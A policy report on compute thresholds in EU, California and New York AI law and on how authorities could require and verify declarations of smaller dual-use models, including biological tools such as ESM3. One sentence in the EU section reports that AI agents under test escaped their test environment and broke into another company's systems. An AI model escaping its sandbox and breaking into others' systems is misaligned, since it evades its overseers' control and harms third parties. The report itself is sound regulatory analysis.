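# Verifying declarations of dual-use AI models trained below regulatory compute thresholds

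## Compute thresholds and the models they leave out

A compute threshold is a legal rule that sorts AI models by how much computation their developers used to train them. Developers with a model above the threshold have the heaviest duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents, while those below it have lighter duties or none. The European Union, California and New York have adopted compute thresholds, and the United States federal government had one from October 2023 to January 2025.

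Most models fall below these thresholds. Some of them are dual-use, meaning they have ordinary uses in fields such as programming or biology but could also give serious help to someone preparing a cyberattack or a weapon. An authority that wants to track these models has to ask their developers to declare them, then check whether the declarations are true and whether any are missing.

### Training, weights and FLOP

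A current AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. The developer repeatedly feeds in data, measures the error in the model's predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, uses a large, broad set of text or other data to give the model its general knowledge. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually with a small fraction of the original computation, to make it better at particular tasks or change how it behaves.

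Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to produce a model's weights. Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. FLOP per second, which is easily confused with this total, measures a chip's speed. Because the totals are so large, laws write them as powers of ten, and 10^26 is a thousand times 10^23.

A data-centre AI chip might plausibly sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, one chip would take about eight years to reach 10^23 FLOP, and a hundred chips would take about a month. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in a month would require a hundred thousand chips.

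Two further practices matter for models below the thresholds. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which gives the new model much of the older one's ability at lower cost. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot withdraw copies that others have already made. A developer that instead keeps the weights on its own servers and answers users' requests from there can watch for misuse and withdraw the model.

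### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A legal threshold must be based on a quantity that developers can calculate and officials can check. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends judging any candidate quantity by how early a developer can determine it, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it.

The main advantage of training compute as a regulatory measure is that developers can estimate it before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) note that training compute is typically proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples. A developer decides both when it books the chips, so it knows roughly whether the model will fall above or below a threshold. Capability tests can't be run until the model exists.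 A rule about how to handle training data, for instance, is of little use to a developer who learns only after training that the rule applied.

Training compute is also fairly easy to measure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article that makes the case for these thresholds at length, notes that a count of operations is comparable across different hardware, and that cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, which leaves a record outside the developer's control. Capability tests have no common unit. Two competent evaluators can choose different tests and reach different answers, and a developer can train a model to do badly on a known test. It is also much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. However, the industry has no standard for which operations to include in a compute count. Bommasani and colleagues were also more cautious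 about outside verification, which may require monitoring the computers the developer uses.

Compute thresholds are useful only if training compute is related to how dangerous a model is. The link comes from what researchers call scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve as training compute, data and model size grow together. Practical abilities improve less evenly. According to the law journal article, early models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and scores rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The dispute makes little difference to a regulator, because either way more compute has tended to produce a more capable model, though not always predictably.

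Compute thresholds also appealed to lawmakers because they could exempt developers with small budgets. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of developing GPT-4 at "much more" than $100 million, and a threshold near that level spares universities, small firms and hobbyists. California's legislature deliberately left smaller models out of its 2025 law, SB 53. In the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it called for tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

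The same number of FLOP produces a more capable model every year. The law journal article cites estimates, now some years old, that algorithmic improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years. The article also cites methods applied after pre-training that improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that developers were turning to "reasoning" at the time of use, which raises performance without a larger pre-training run, while the laws were still based on the assumption that more capable models would come from larger runs. The 10^26 threshold no longer covers every frontier model. Anthropic said most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained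 with less compute than that, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these points. The law journal article treats the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and recommends that regulators have the power to revise it. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, and that it may work best as an easily applied first screen. Regulators then need another way to check the models that fall below the threshold.

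### The lines and what lies below them

The table sets out the main lines. In every case the duty begins above the stated figure.

| Rule | Line | What crossing it means | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Indicates a general-purpose model, whose provider owes technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data | Duties apply since August 2025 |
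| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Creates a presumption of systemic risk, which adds model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity duties | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Makes the model a "frontier model", with transparency and incident reports; developers with revenue above $500 million owe more | Enacted September 2025 |
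| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Same definition of "frontier model" and same revenue line for the heavier duties | Final text signed March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110, general line | 10^26 operations | Triggered reports to the federal government | Issued October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, biological line | 10^23 operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data | Triggered the same reports | Issued October 2023; revoked January 2025 |

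Older descriptions of New York's RAISE Act are out of date because the act has been amended. The bill that the legislature first passed combined the 10^26 threshold with a second test, training costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. It also used compute to decide which developers counted as large. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no cost test and adopts California's definition of a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

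"Below the threshold" means something different under each of these rules. The EU's lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is only a rule of thumb. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, and a model below the threshold can exceptionally be one if it performs a wide range of tasks competently. The consultation version proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure to 10^23 after concluding that its examples of models below that level came from academic and non-profit research groups that the act was not meant to reach.

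A model between the EU's two compute thresholds is regulated under the lighter set of duties, but its provider cannot rely on staying below 10^25 to avoid the heavier set. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the act as it stood on 27 July 2026, the 10^25 presumption still applies, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

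California has no such route. Under SB 53, a model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer is not a frontier model. The law encourages, but does not require, companies that have trained or begun training a frontier model to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller models too. This encouragement does not extend to developers whose models have all stayed below the threshold. The legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether someone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

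The rules also differ in which compute they count. The EU counts all compute intended to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by another model). California and New York count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) or other material modification by the developer. Many published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. If a company used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and another 2 × 10^24 for synthetic data and fine-tuning, a published estimate might put the model below the EU's upper threshold even though the legal total, 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, exceeds it.

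A model can be above one threshold and below another. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German magazine article, gives an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That is nearly four times the EU's systemic-risk threshold but well under half of California's. The gap is wider for specialised models. The executive order would have required a report on a model trained on protein and DNA sequences with 5 × 10^23 operations. The same model would fall far below the two state thresholds, and it would not meet the EU's indicative test because it generates neither language nor pictures. Since January 2025, no threshold in the table has covered such a model, regardless of what it can do in a laboratory.

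### Correct filings and complete sets of filings

A declaration is a formal statement to an authority about who made a model, how they made it, what they made it from, and what it can do. The declarant files the declaration, and the verifier checks it. The verifier must assess both correctness (whether what the declarant filed is true) and completeness (whether everyone who should have filed did so for every model the rule covers).

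Suppose a country requires developers to declare every model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can write working attack code, and ten developers have one such model each. In the first year, seven of them file, and inspectors confirm every figure. The filings are correct but the set is incomplete, and the three missing models may well be the ones that mattered. The next year all ten developers file, which makes the set complete, but two of the filings are false because they name the wrong parent model to hide that the developers distilled a competitor's product.

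Getting better at checking filings does not help much with finding missing ones, or the reverse. If an inspector picks 50 filings at random from a large register and finds no errors, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 6 per cent of all the filings are false. The audit gives no estimate of how many models are missing from the register. To check a filing, the inspector starts with a document and a named company, and can ask that company for logs, weights or access to staff. To find a missing filing, the inspector has to start from another source, such as records of chip sales, cloud accounts or public download sites, and work back to an undeclared model.

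Understating training compute can cause either failure. A developer who files the lower figure has made an incorrect declaration, but if that figure is below the threshold, the developer may never file at all. Bommasani and colleagues warned about rules that leave regulated companies to decide whether they are covered. They cited an earlier New York AI policy under which widespread non-reporting left officials unable to tell who was exempt and who was ignoring the law.

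Lower thresholds make it harder to obtain a complete set of declarations, mainly because they cover more models. According to the law journal article, only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP by 2017, and more than 200 had by the time of writing. Smaller training runs are also harder to notice. A run at 10^26 FLOP takes a data centre that is hard to overlook, whereas renting a hundred chips for a month is an ordinary order for a cloud company. Openly released models can also be copied and altered by people who may never have dealt with a regulator. An authority can come close to identifying every developer before anyone files when there are only a handful of giant ones, but not when there are hundreds of smaller ones. Even if every entry in its register is accurate, the register may cover only the developers who were willing to come forward.

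## Choosing which smaller models must be declared

An authority that wants declarations of models below the existing thresholds must first decide which models to cover. It can lower the general compute threshold, set separate thresholds for fields such as biology, or require a declaration for any model with a dangerous capability. It can also base the requirement on the training data or the developer's size. Depending on the rule, it could receive a few dozen declarations or well over a thousand, and two rules that produce the same number may cover almost entirely different models.

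### The evidence that small models matter

*Small models, big threats* (2026), by Prateek Puri of the US policy research organisation RAND, estimates how quickly the model size needed for a given level of performance has fallen. Puri collected scores for more than 5,000 open language models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. He averaged each model's results on six benchmarks (standard tests) of skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. He then took the size required to beat a given average at a given date as the 25th percentile of size among the models above that score. For an average of 35 per cent, a respectable score given that the best model on the leaderboard reached only 52 per cent, the required size fell roughly tenfold in a year. Puri consulted his sources in May 2025, so the year was about 2024–25.

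Puri next estimated what an attacker would need to run such models. He took past cases of disinformation, spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to a particular target), voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, and broke each into the posts, images and audio clips an attacker would have to generate. One was a Brexit disinformation campaign of some 50,000 to 100,000 posts. He generated sample items on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (weights), and measured the processing power and memory speed each item required. Because image size, message length and other details were uncertain, he repeated the calculation with many plausible values. For every type of campaign, a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could handle a large part of the resulting range. Ten V100s, which would cost a few thousand dollars on eBay, could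 handle even the upper estimates for every type.

He then measured five ordinary workloads: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing call-centre audio, detecting spam and training a recommendation engine. Each used more compute than any of the campaigns. With the compute for one typical academic experiment, an attacker could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. A compute limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also block all five workloads. A duty to declare would stop nobody, but an authority still could not use the amount of compute to tell harmful projects from harmless ones.

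Puri acknowledges that developers may tune models to score well on benchmarks without making them more useful, and that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters can carry out the campaigns. He cites partial evidence that they can. In one experiment, models as small as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and in others people spotted synthetic images or voices only about 60 per cent of the time. These results support the assumption that such models can carry out fraud and propaganda campaigns, but Puri did not simulate network intrusions or biological design, which require different abilities.

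His figures are also for the compute used to run a model, whereas the legal thresholds count the compute used to train it. A common rule of thumb for training a language model is six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or part of one). A 30-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the EU's lower threshold and well below its upper one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and fall below both. Some of the audio generators in the listening experiments have fewer than 10 million parameters, and no workable compute threshold would cover them. For voice fraud, other defences that Puri discusses, such as software that detects cloned voices, look more promising than a register of models.

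### A lower general threshold

The simplest rule to write and follow is a lower compute threshold. As of mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a database of AI models, had identified 33 public models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might have reached that level. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the number at 324 or more for a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which is roughly the scale of GPT-3 according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP would cover about ten times as many models.

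The present totals must be higher, because both counts are more than a year old and leave out models that developers never announced. Epoch AI also counts each new training run only once, however many versions the developer makes from it. Only 156 of the 324 models met its test of notability, which a model can meet by being heavily cited, being widely used or setting a record score. An authority could easily overlook models like the other 168.

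A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover many of the general language models that Puri has in mind. It would also cover many models with no obvious use in an attack and miss nearly all the small specialised ones. As training becomes more efficient, the authority would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would require more models to be declared. The tenfold fall in size that Puri measured probably overstates the fall in training compute, because developers often train small models for longer to make up for their size.

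### The size of the developer

Bommasani and colleagues advise against general thresholds based on organisation size for AI. Lawmakers often use such thresholds to spare small organisations paperwork. In the example they give, US workplace safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. But small companies can build influential models, as the Chinese firm DeepSeek did, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were fairly small by headcount in 2025. A size threshold would also cover huge companies in other industries that were only trying out AI.

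Organisation size is an even worse guide in biology, where universities make most of the published models. If the authority applied a headcount or revenue test to a whole university, it would cover a three-person laboratory at a large university but exempt a well-funded start-up. Applying the test to each laboratory instead would exempt nearly everyone. The authority also could not predict how many filings to expect, since an organisation's size is a poor predictor of how many dual-use models it has. The number of users is a better measure of a model's effect on the public, but developers of open models often do not know how many people use them.

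### Evidence of dangerous capability

Bommasani and colleagues recommend matching the trigger to the purpose of the rule. If the purpose is to discourage misuse, they suggest sorting developers by how their models perform on tests of the relevant abilities. Such a rule would cover dangerous models and exempt harmless ones, whatever their size.

A rule on which smaller models must be declared needs a definition that two developers would apply in the same way, and the leading companies do not share one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the companies' published safety policies. OpenAI's thresholds for cyber risk described what a model can do, such as automating an attack from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depended on how much harm the model would add. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber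 threshold. The same model could therefore cross one of OpenAI's thresholds without crossing Google DeepMind's.

Anterola and colleagues propose converting all of these into expected yearly harm. For each route of attack, expected harm is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The model's contribution is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $20 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the total becomes $36 million, and the model accounts for $16 million of it. A further multiplier reflects how the developer releases the model, and it can be higher for open weights because users can copy the model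 and remove its safeguards. The inputs are weak, because Anterola and colleagues used their own illustrative estimates for cyber risk and found too little evidence to set any figure for biology.

A capability rule also depends on somebody testing the model. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, and developers reported a risk-related evaluation for only 2.3 per cent of them. Leading general-purpose language models made up 68 per cent of that 2.3 per cent, which leaves about nine other models. If the law required developers to declare whatever their tests showed to be dangerous, nearly all makers of specialised biology models could comply without declaring anything.

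Ordering all developers to test their models has drawbacks. Halstead warned in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2024) that testing a biological design tool can mean producing a new dangerous design, then checking in a laboratory whether it works. He suggested that governments begin by reading the published literature for signs of dangerous abilities and keep their assessments confidential. An authority that did this could name the models it wanted declared without waiting for developers to test them.

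### Biological models and the limits of compute

Compute is a particularly poor guide to biological risk. Only a small share of the models in the Epoch AI database have a compute estimate, and those estimates range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second could perform 10^17 operations in about four minutes. Epoch AI thinks the availability and quality of data limit what these models can do more than compute does, and suspects that compute matters even less for misuse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, reported in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) that purpose-built tools still outperform large biological models on specific tasks. A small model that predicts the effects of mutations in one family of viruses could be more useful to an attacker than a far larger one that covers proteins in general.

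Halstead found that only three publicly known models appeared to exceed the biological threshold in the revoked US executive order in 2024. The number was unlikely to grow quickly, because Villalobos and Atanasov found in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that training compute in the field rose fast from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly afterwards. A lower threshold would cover more models, but there are too few compute estimates to say how many.

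RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, scored biological tools on their misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability in their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. According to Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the team searched eight types of tool, from protein engineering to the prediction of pathogens' properties. It found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and selected 57 advanced ones to score. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 of the 57 were rated "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they warranted case-by-case follow-up. Several of the Red tools could help predict mutations that let a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Zakaria reports that more than 60 per cent of the tools in the highest category were open source.

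An authority that required declarations only for Red and Amber tools would receive 28, few enough for a small group of specialists to examine closely. But somebody has to assess a tool before its developer has any duty to declare it, and new tools appear quickly. Most of the 57 had come out in the 18 months before the research. RAND is now building a successor that it plans to update continuously, with automated searches for new tools and a calculator that lets developers estimate the risk of their own, which could help them judge whether to expect a place on the list. Neither the index nor the Epoch AI database reveals much about models that drug companies build and keep in-house.

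### The dispute over ESM3

ESM3, a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale, has become a test of whether existing law covers biological models. A user gives the model part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it predicts the missing parts. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters and open weights. The company offers the versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters only through its own servers, with safety filtering.

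The EU AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply only to general-purpose models, so the European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP only if it counts as general-purpose. To qualify, a model must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, found support in the act for including ESM3. Under one of the act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal articles, models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training count as general. ESM3 can also do several tasks within protein science, and the act's criteria for designating systemic-risk models mention biological sequences as a type of input and output.

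The Commission's guidelines, however, use a language test, because the Commission reasons that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. The guidelines also list a model of weather or physical systems as an example that falls outside the rules. Qureshi and colleagues concluded that the act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They want the Commission to designate ESM3 under a broader reading of "general-purpose" and to revise the guidelines, which are not binding. They also discuss amending the act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general, and using other instruments such as export controls.

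The amendment would be slow, but it fits the problem best. A protein model's usefulness to someone designing a pathogen does not depend on whether it can also write an essay, so an authority drafting a declaration rule has no reason to limit the rule to general-purpose models.

The compute figure in the ESM3 paper also needs correcting. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, with 771 billion training tokens, and conclude that even this version is ten times above the EU's lower threshold. That figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, because the rule of thumb gives about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the 98-billion-parameter version and only about 6.5 × 10^21 for the smallest. If so, the open version is well below 10^23 FLOP and would escape both the language test and a biological threshold set at that level.

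### Training data as a trigger

If data limits what biological models can do, an authority could base the duty to declare a model on its training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels for controlling access to data. An authority could use the same definitions to decide who must declare a model.

| Level | What the data could teach a model |
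|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and similar organisms) |
| 2 | Traits such as host range and the ability to jump between species, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics |
| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, in virus families likely to infect humans |
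| 4 | Enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion, in variants from families likely to cause human pandemics |

A rule could require a declaration for any model trained on data from Levels 3 and 4, whatever its size. Early experiments support the link between training data and ability. When ESM3's developers removed viral proteins from its training data, it did noticeably worse on virus-related benchmarks. Evo 2, a genome model, was poor at predicting the fitness of human viruses because its developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes. Some of the researchers behind the data levels then fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity. Fine-tuning usually adds little to a model's total compute, so a compute threshold would probably have missed this change, which a rule based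 on data would have covered.

Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels preliminary. The levels are based on the assumption that a model learns abilities close to what its data describes, yet some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences, without laboratory measurements of what the viruses do. If models can generalise that well from sequences, a rule limited to Levels 3 and 4 would miss them. The proposed controls also cover only newly created data, so anyone could still train on data that is already public.

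Of the 1,009 models in the Epoch AI database with known training data, 38 (about 4 per cent) used GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences. This gives a rough idea of how many models a rule based on viral data would cover. A broad rule would cover more, because other databases also contain viral material. A rule limited to the two highest levels might cover fewer, since sequences alone generally belong to Level 1.

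Developers know what data they plan to use before training starts, so they can tell early whether they must file. Checking is harder for outsiders, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that they may have no way to observe even the amount of training data. Controlled access to the data would help. For Levels 3 and 4, Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to bring their code to a secure computing environment instead of taking the data away. The environment's operator would have a record of each model trained there, which an authority could compare with the declarations it received.

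### The argument over burden

A broad declaration requirement would heavily burden people without compliance departments. Bloomfield and colleagues report that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and that researchers have found some of the decisions arbitrary and hard to appeal. A declaration office could easily repeat those mistakes. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend writing rules that a scientist can apply without guessing, guaranteeing a date for each decision, allowing appeals to a neutral body, and paying for shared secure computing so that small laboratories can comply. Shared secure computing is expensive, but a simple declaration need not involve it, though one triggered by restricted data might.

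Much of the information needed for a declaration is already public for published models. About 58 per cent of the models in the Epoch AI database have public code for running them, and 46 per cent have public training data. Epoch AI built the database by searching roughly 34,000 candidate papers and using language models to filter them and extract details. An authority could draft declarations the same way and ask developers to correct them. This would reduce the burden of declaring, but the authority would learn less from the declarations, since most of each draft would come from public papers. The authority would learn most from questions that papers rarely answer, such as whether the developer assessed the risks before release (only 2.5 per cent of the models have a documented assessment), and from companies that do not publish at all.

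Critics also worry about large numbers of useless filings. Bommasani and colleagues raise the same concern about incident reports, where overly broad criteria can obscure the important cases. They advise starting with narrow criteria and revising them as reports come in. The counts from Epoch AI, Halstead and RAND show that the seriousness of the problem depends on what triggers a declaration.

| Trigger | Models it would bring in | Main omission |
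|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | 33, possibly 22 more (mid-2025) | Every biology-specific model |
| More than 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 (May 2025) | Small specialised models |
| More than 10^23 FLOP, biological sequence data | About 3 (2024) | Nearly all biological tools |
| Any biological model | 1,196 in the database of releases since September 2024 | Unpublished models |
| Red or Amber in the Global Risk Index | 28 of 57 assessed | Tools nobody has assessed |
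| Trained on GISAID data | 38 of 1,009 with known data | Models trained on other viral data |

Requiring developers to declare every biological model would produce the flood of filings that critics fear. An authority could exclude many of these models based on their function. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, focuses on tools that contribute materially to biological design, engineering, optimisation or experimental planning, and largely sets aside those for harmless classification, interpretation or quality control. The authority would have to revisit its exclusions, however, because a tool's function can change. Zakaria notes that connecting a specialised tool to a general-purpose AI system that can plan and reason may make misuse easier.

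A deeper objection is that these tools may add little risk. Qureshi and colleagues cite Peppin (2025) for the view that current biological tools, though highly capable, are unlikely to increase biological risk in the real world. The US National Academies' report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found that AI models have limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. The experts NTI consulted in spring 2026 saw continued refinement of the tools but no fundamental shift. Halstead observed that thousands of people could already create viruses from scratch without AI.

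Qureshi and colleagues reply that a tool can matter without making an attack possible by itself. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. If each step had a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all seven would be 0.5^7, or about 0.8 per cent. Raising four of the steps to 70 per cent would increase the overall chance to about 3 per cent, nearly four times as high. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Qureshi and colleagues say that their ratings are subjective and that their model treats getting materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection as a single step.

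Banning most biological tools, or making their developers run costly tests, would be hard to justify on this evidence. A short declaration is easier to defend because it restricts nobody and would give the authority some of the information it needs to settle the question. A mixed rule could require declarations for general models above 10^23 FLOP, biological tools on a published list, and any model trained on the most sensitive pathogen data. Based on the 2025 counts, that might mean around 400 filings, excluding altered copies. Small developers would not be exempt, but they could get help with the form and more time to file it.

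## What developers must declare today, and what authorities receive

A mixed rule of that kind would be new, but existing duties give some idea of how developers would respond. The European Union and China both place duties on developers of models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. The United States required developers to report to the federal government only on the largest training runs and large biological models, and only for 15 months. It now relies on a voluntary federal review and on state laws, the strictest of which apply only to large developers.

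### What the EU asks of every provider

The EU AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops or commissions a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider must keep technical documentation up to date, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

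The technical documentation comes closest to a declaration. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, along with the results of any evaluations. The provider keeps this documentation and hands it over only if the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, asks for it.

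The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists what providers should send through the AI Office's secure upload service. The list mostly concerns models with systemic risk and does not include ordinary technical documentation. Providers that have not signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice should also send a report on how they plan to comply with the AI Act.

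Suppose a French company that has signed the code trains a programming model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. It writes the documentation, adopts a copyright policy, informs its business customers, posts the training summary on its website and starts selling access. The company has complied with the act, though the AI Office may not know the model exists.

Open-source providers have fewer obligations. A provider need not write the technical documentation or the guide for other companies if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence, makes no money from it, and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Such a provider also need not appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

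Weights alone do not reveal what data the developer used, how much compute the training took or whether anyone tested the model for dangerous abilities. The Commission nevertheless justifies the exemption on the grounds that open release already provides transparency. If the AI Office asks an exempt provider for technical documentation, the provider may have none. For a small open-weight model, the training summary may be the only account of how the developer made it.

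Some models are outside these duties for now. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before 2 August 2025. The Commission does not intend to apply the rules to models still in testing, according to an official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official made an exception for a model that escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face.

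### Designating a model below 10^25 FLOP

If the Commission designates a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, the heavier duties apply and any open-source exemption ends. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, which has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

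The act lists the criteria in an annex, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. The Commission must consider the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or a substitute such as cost or energy use), and the kinds of input and output the model handles. It must also consider test results, the number of registered users and the model's reach in the EU market. The act presumes that a model has a high impact on that market once its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

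The criteria on users and reach suit a widely sold product better than a specialised open-weight model, whose developer may have no registered users. The Commission also cannot designate a model unless it knows the model exists. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach 10^25 FLOP, but has no such duty for models that stay below that threshold, so the Commission has to learn of those models some other way.

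### What the training-data summaries have yielded

Outsiders can check compliance with the training summary duty more easily than with the other duties, because providers must publish the summary. The AI Office's template, issued in July 2025, is a six-page form with no section on dangerous capabilities. Providers use it to identify themselves and the model, and to describe where the training data came from and what they did to respect copyright and remove illegal content.

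The duty took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year, and few providers complied at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five summaries by 12 January 2026, after what it calls an exhaustive search. Only four providers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*. In March, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none.

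Many more summaries appeared around the time enforcement began. On 7 August, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, counted 39 summaries and 20 models without one. The lab's later tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with a summary in the August count, but the later tally also includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

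Dividing 80 by 126 does not give the share of models that comply, because one summary can cover several models, some of the 80 summaries are for older models that did not need one yet, and the group calls its list of missing summaries preliminary. The group can also list only the models it knows about. Epoch AI had counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, and those already on the EU market have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

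The group could not find summaries for some models that would interest an authority concerned with dual use, including Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. It did find one for Microsoft's MAI Cyber 1 Flash.

Small developers' summaries got the best grades. One of Pleias's summaries got an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, and the Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus model got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. OpenAI's summaries typically got a C+ and a D+, and DeepSeek's got a D+ on both measures. Small teams can evidently complete the six-page form, though developers that already publish their data have less to write and less reason to withhold information.

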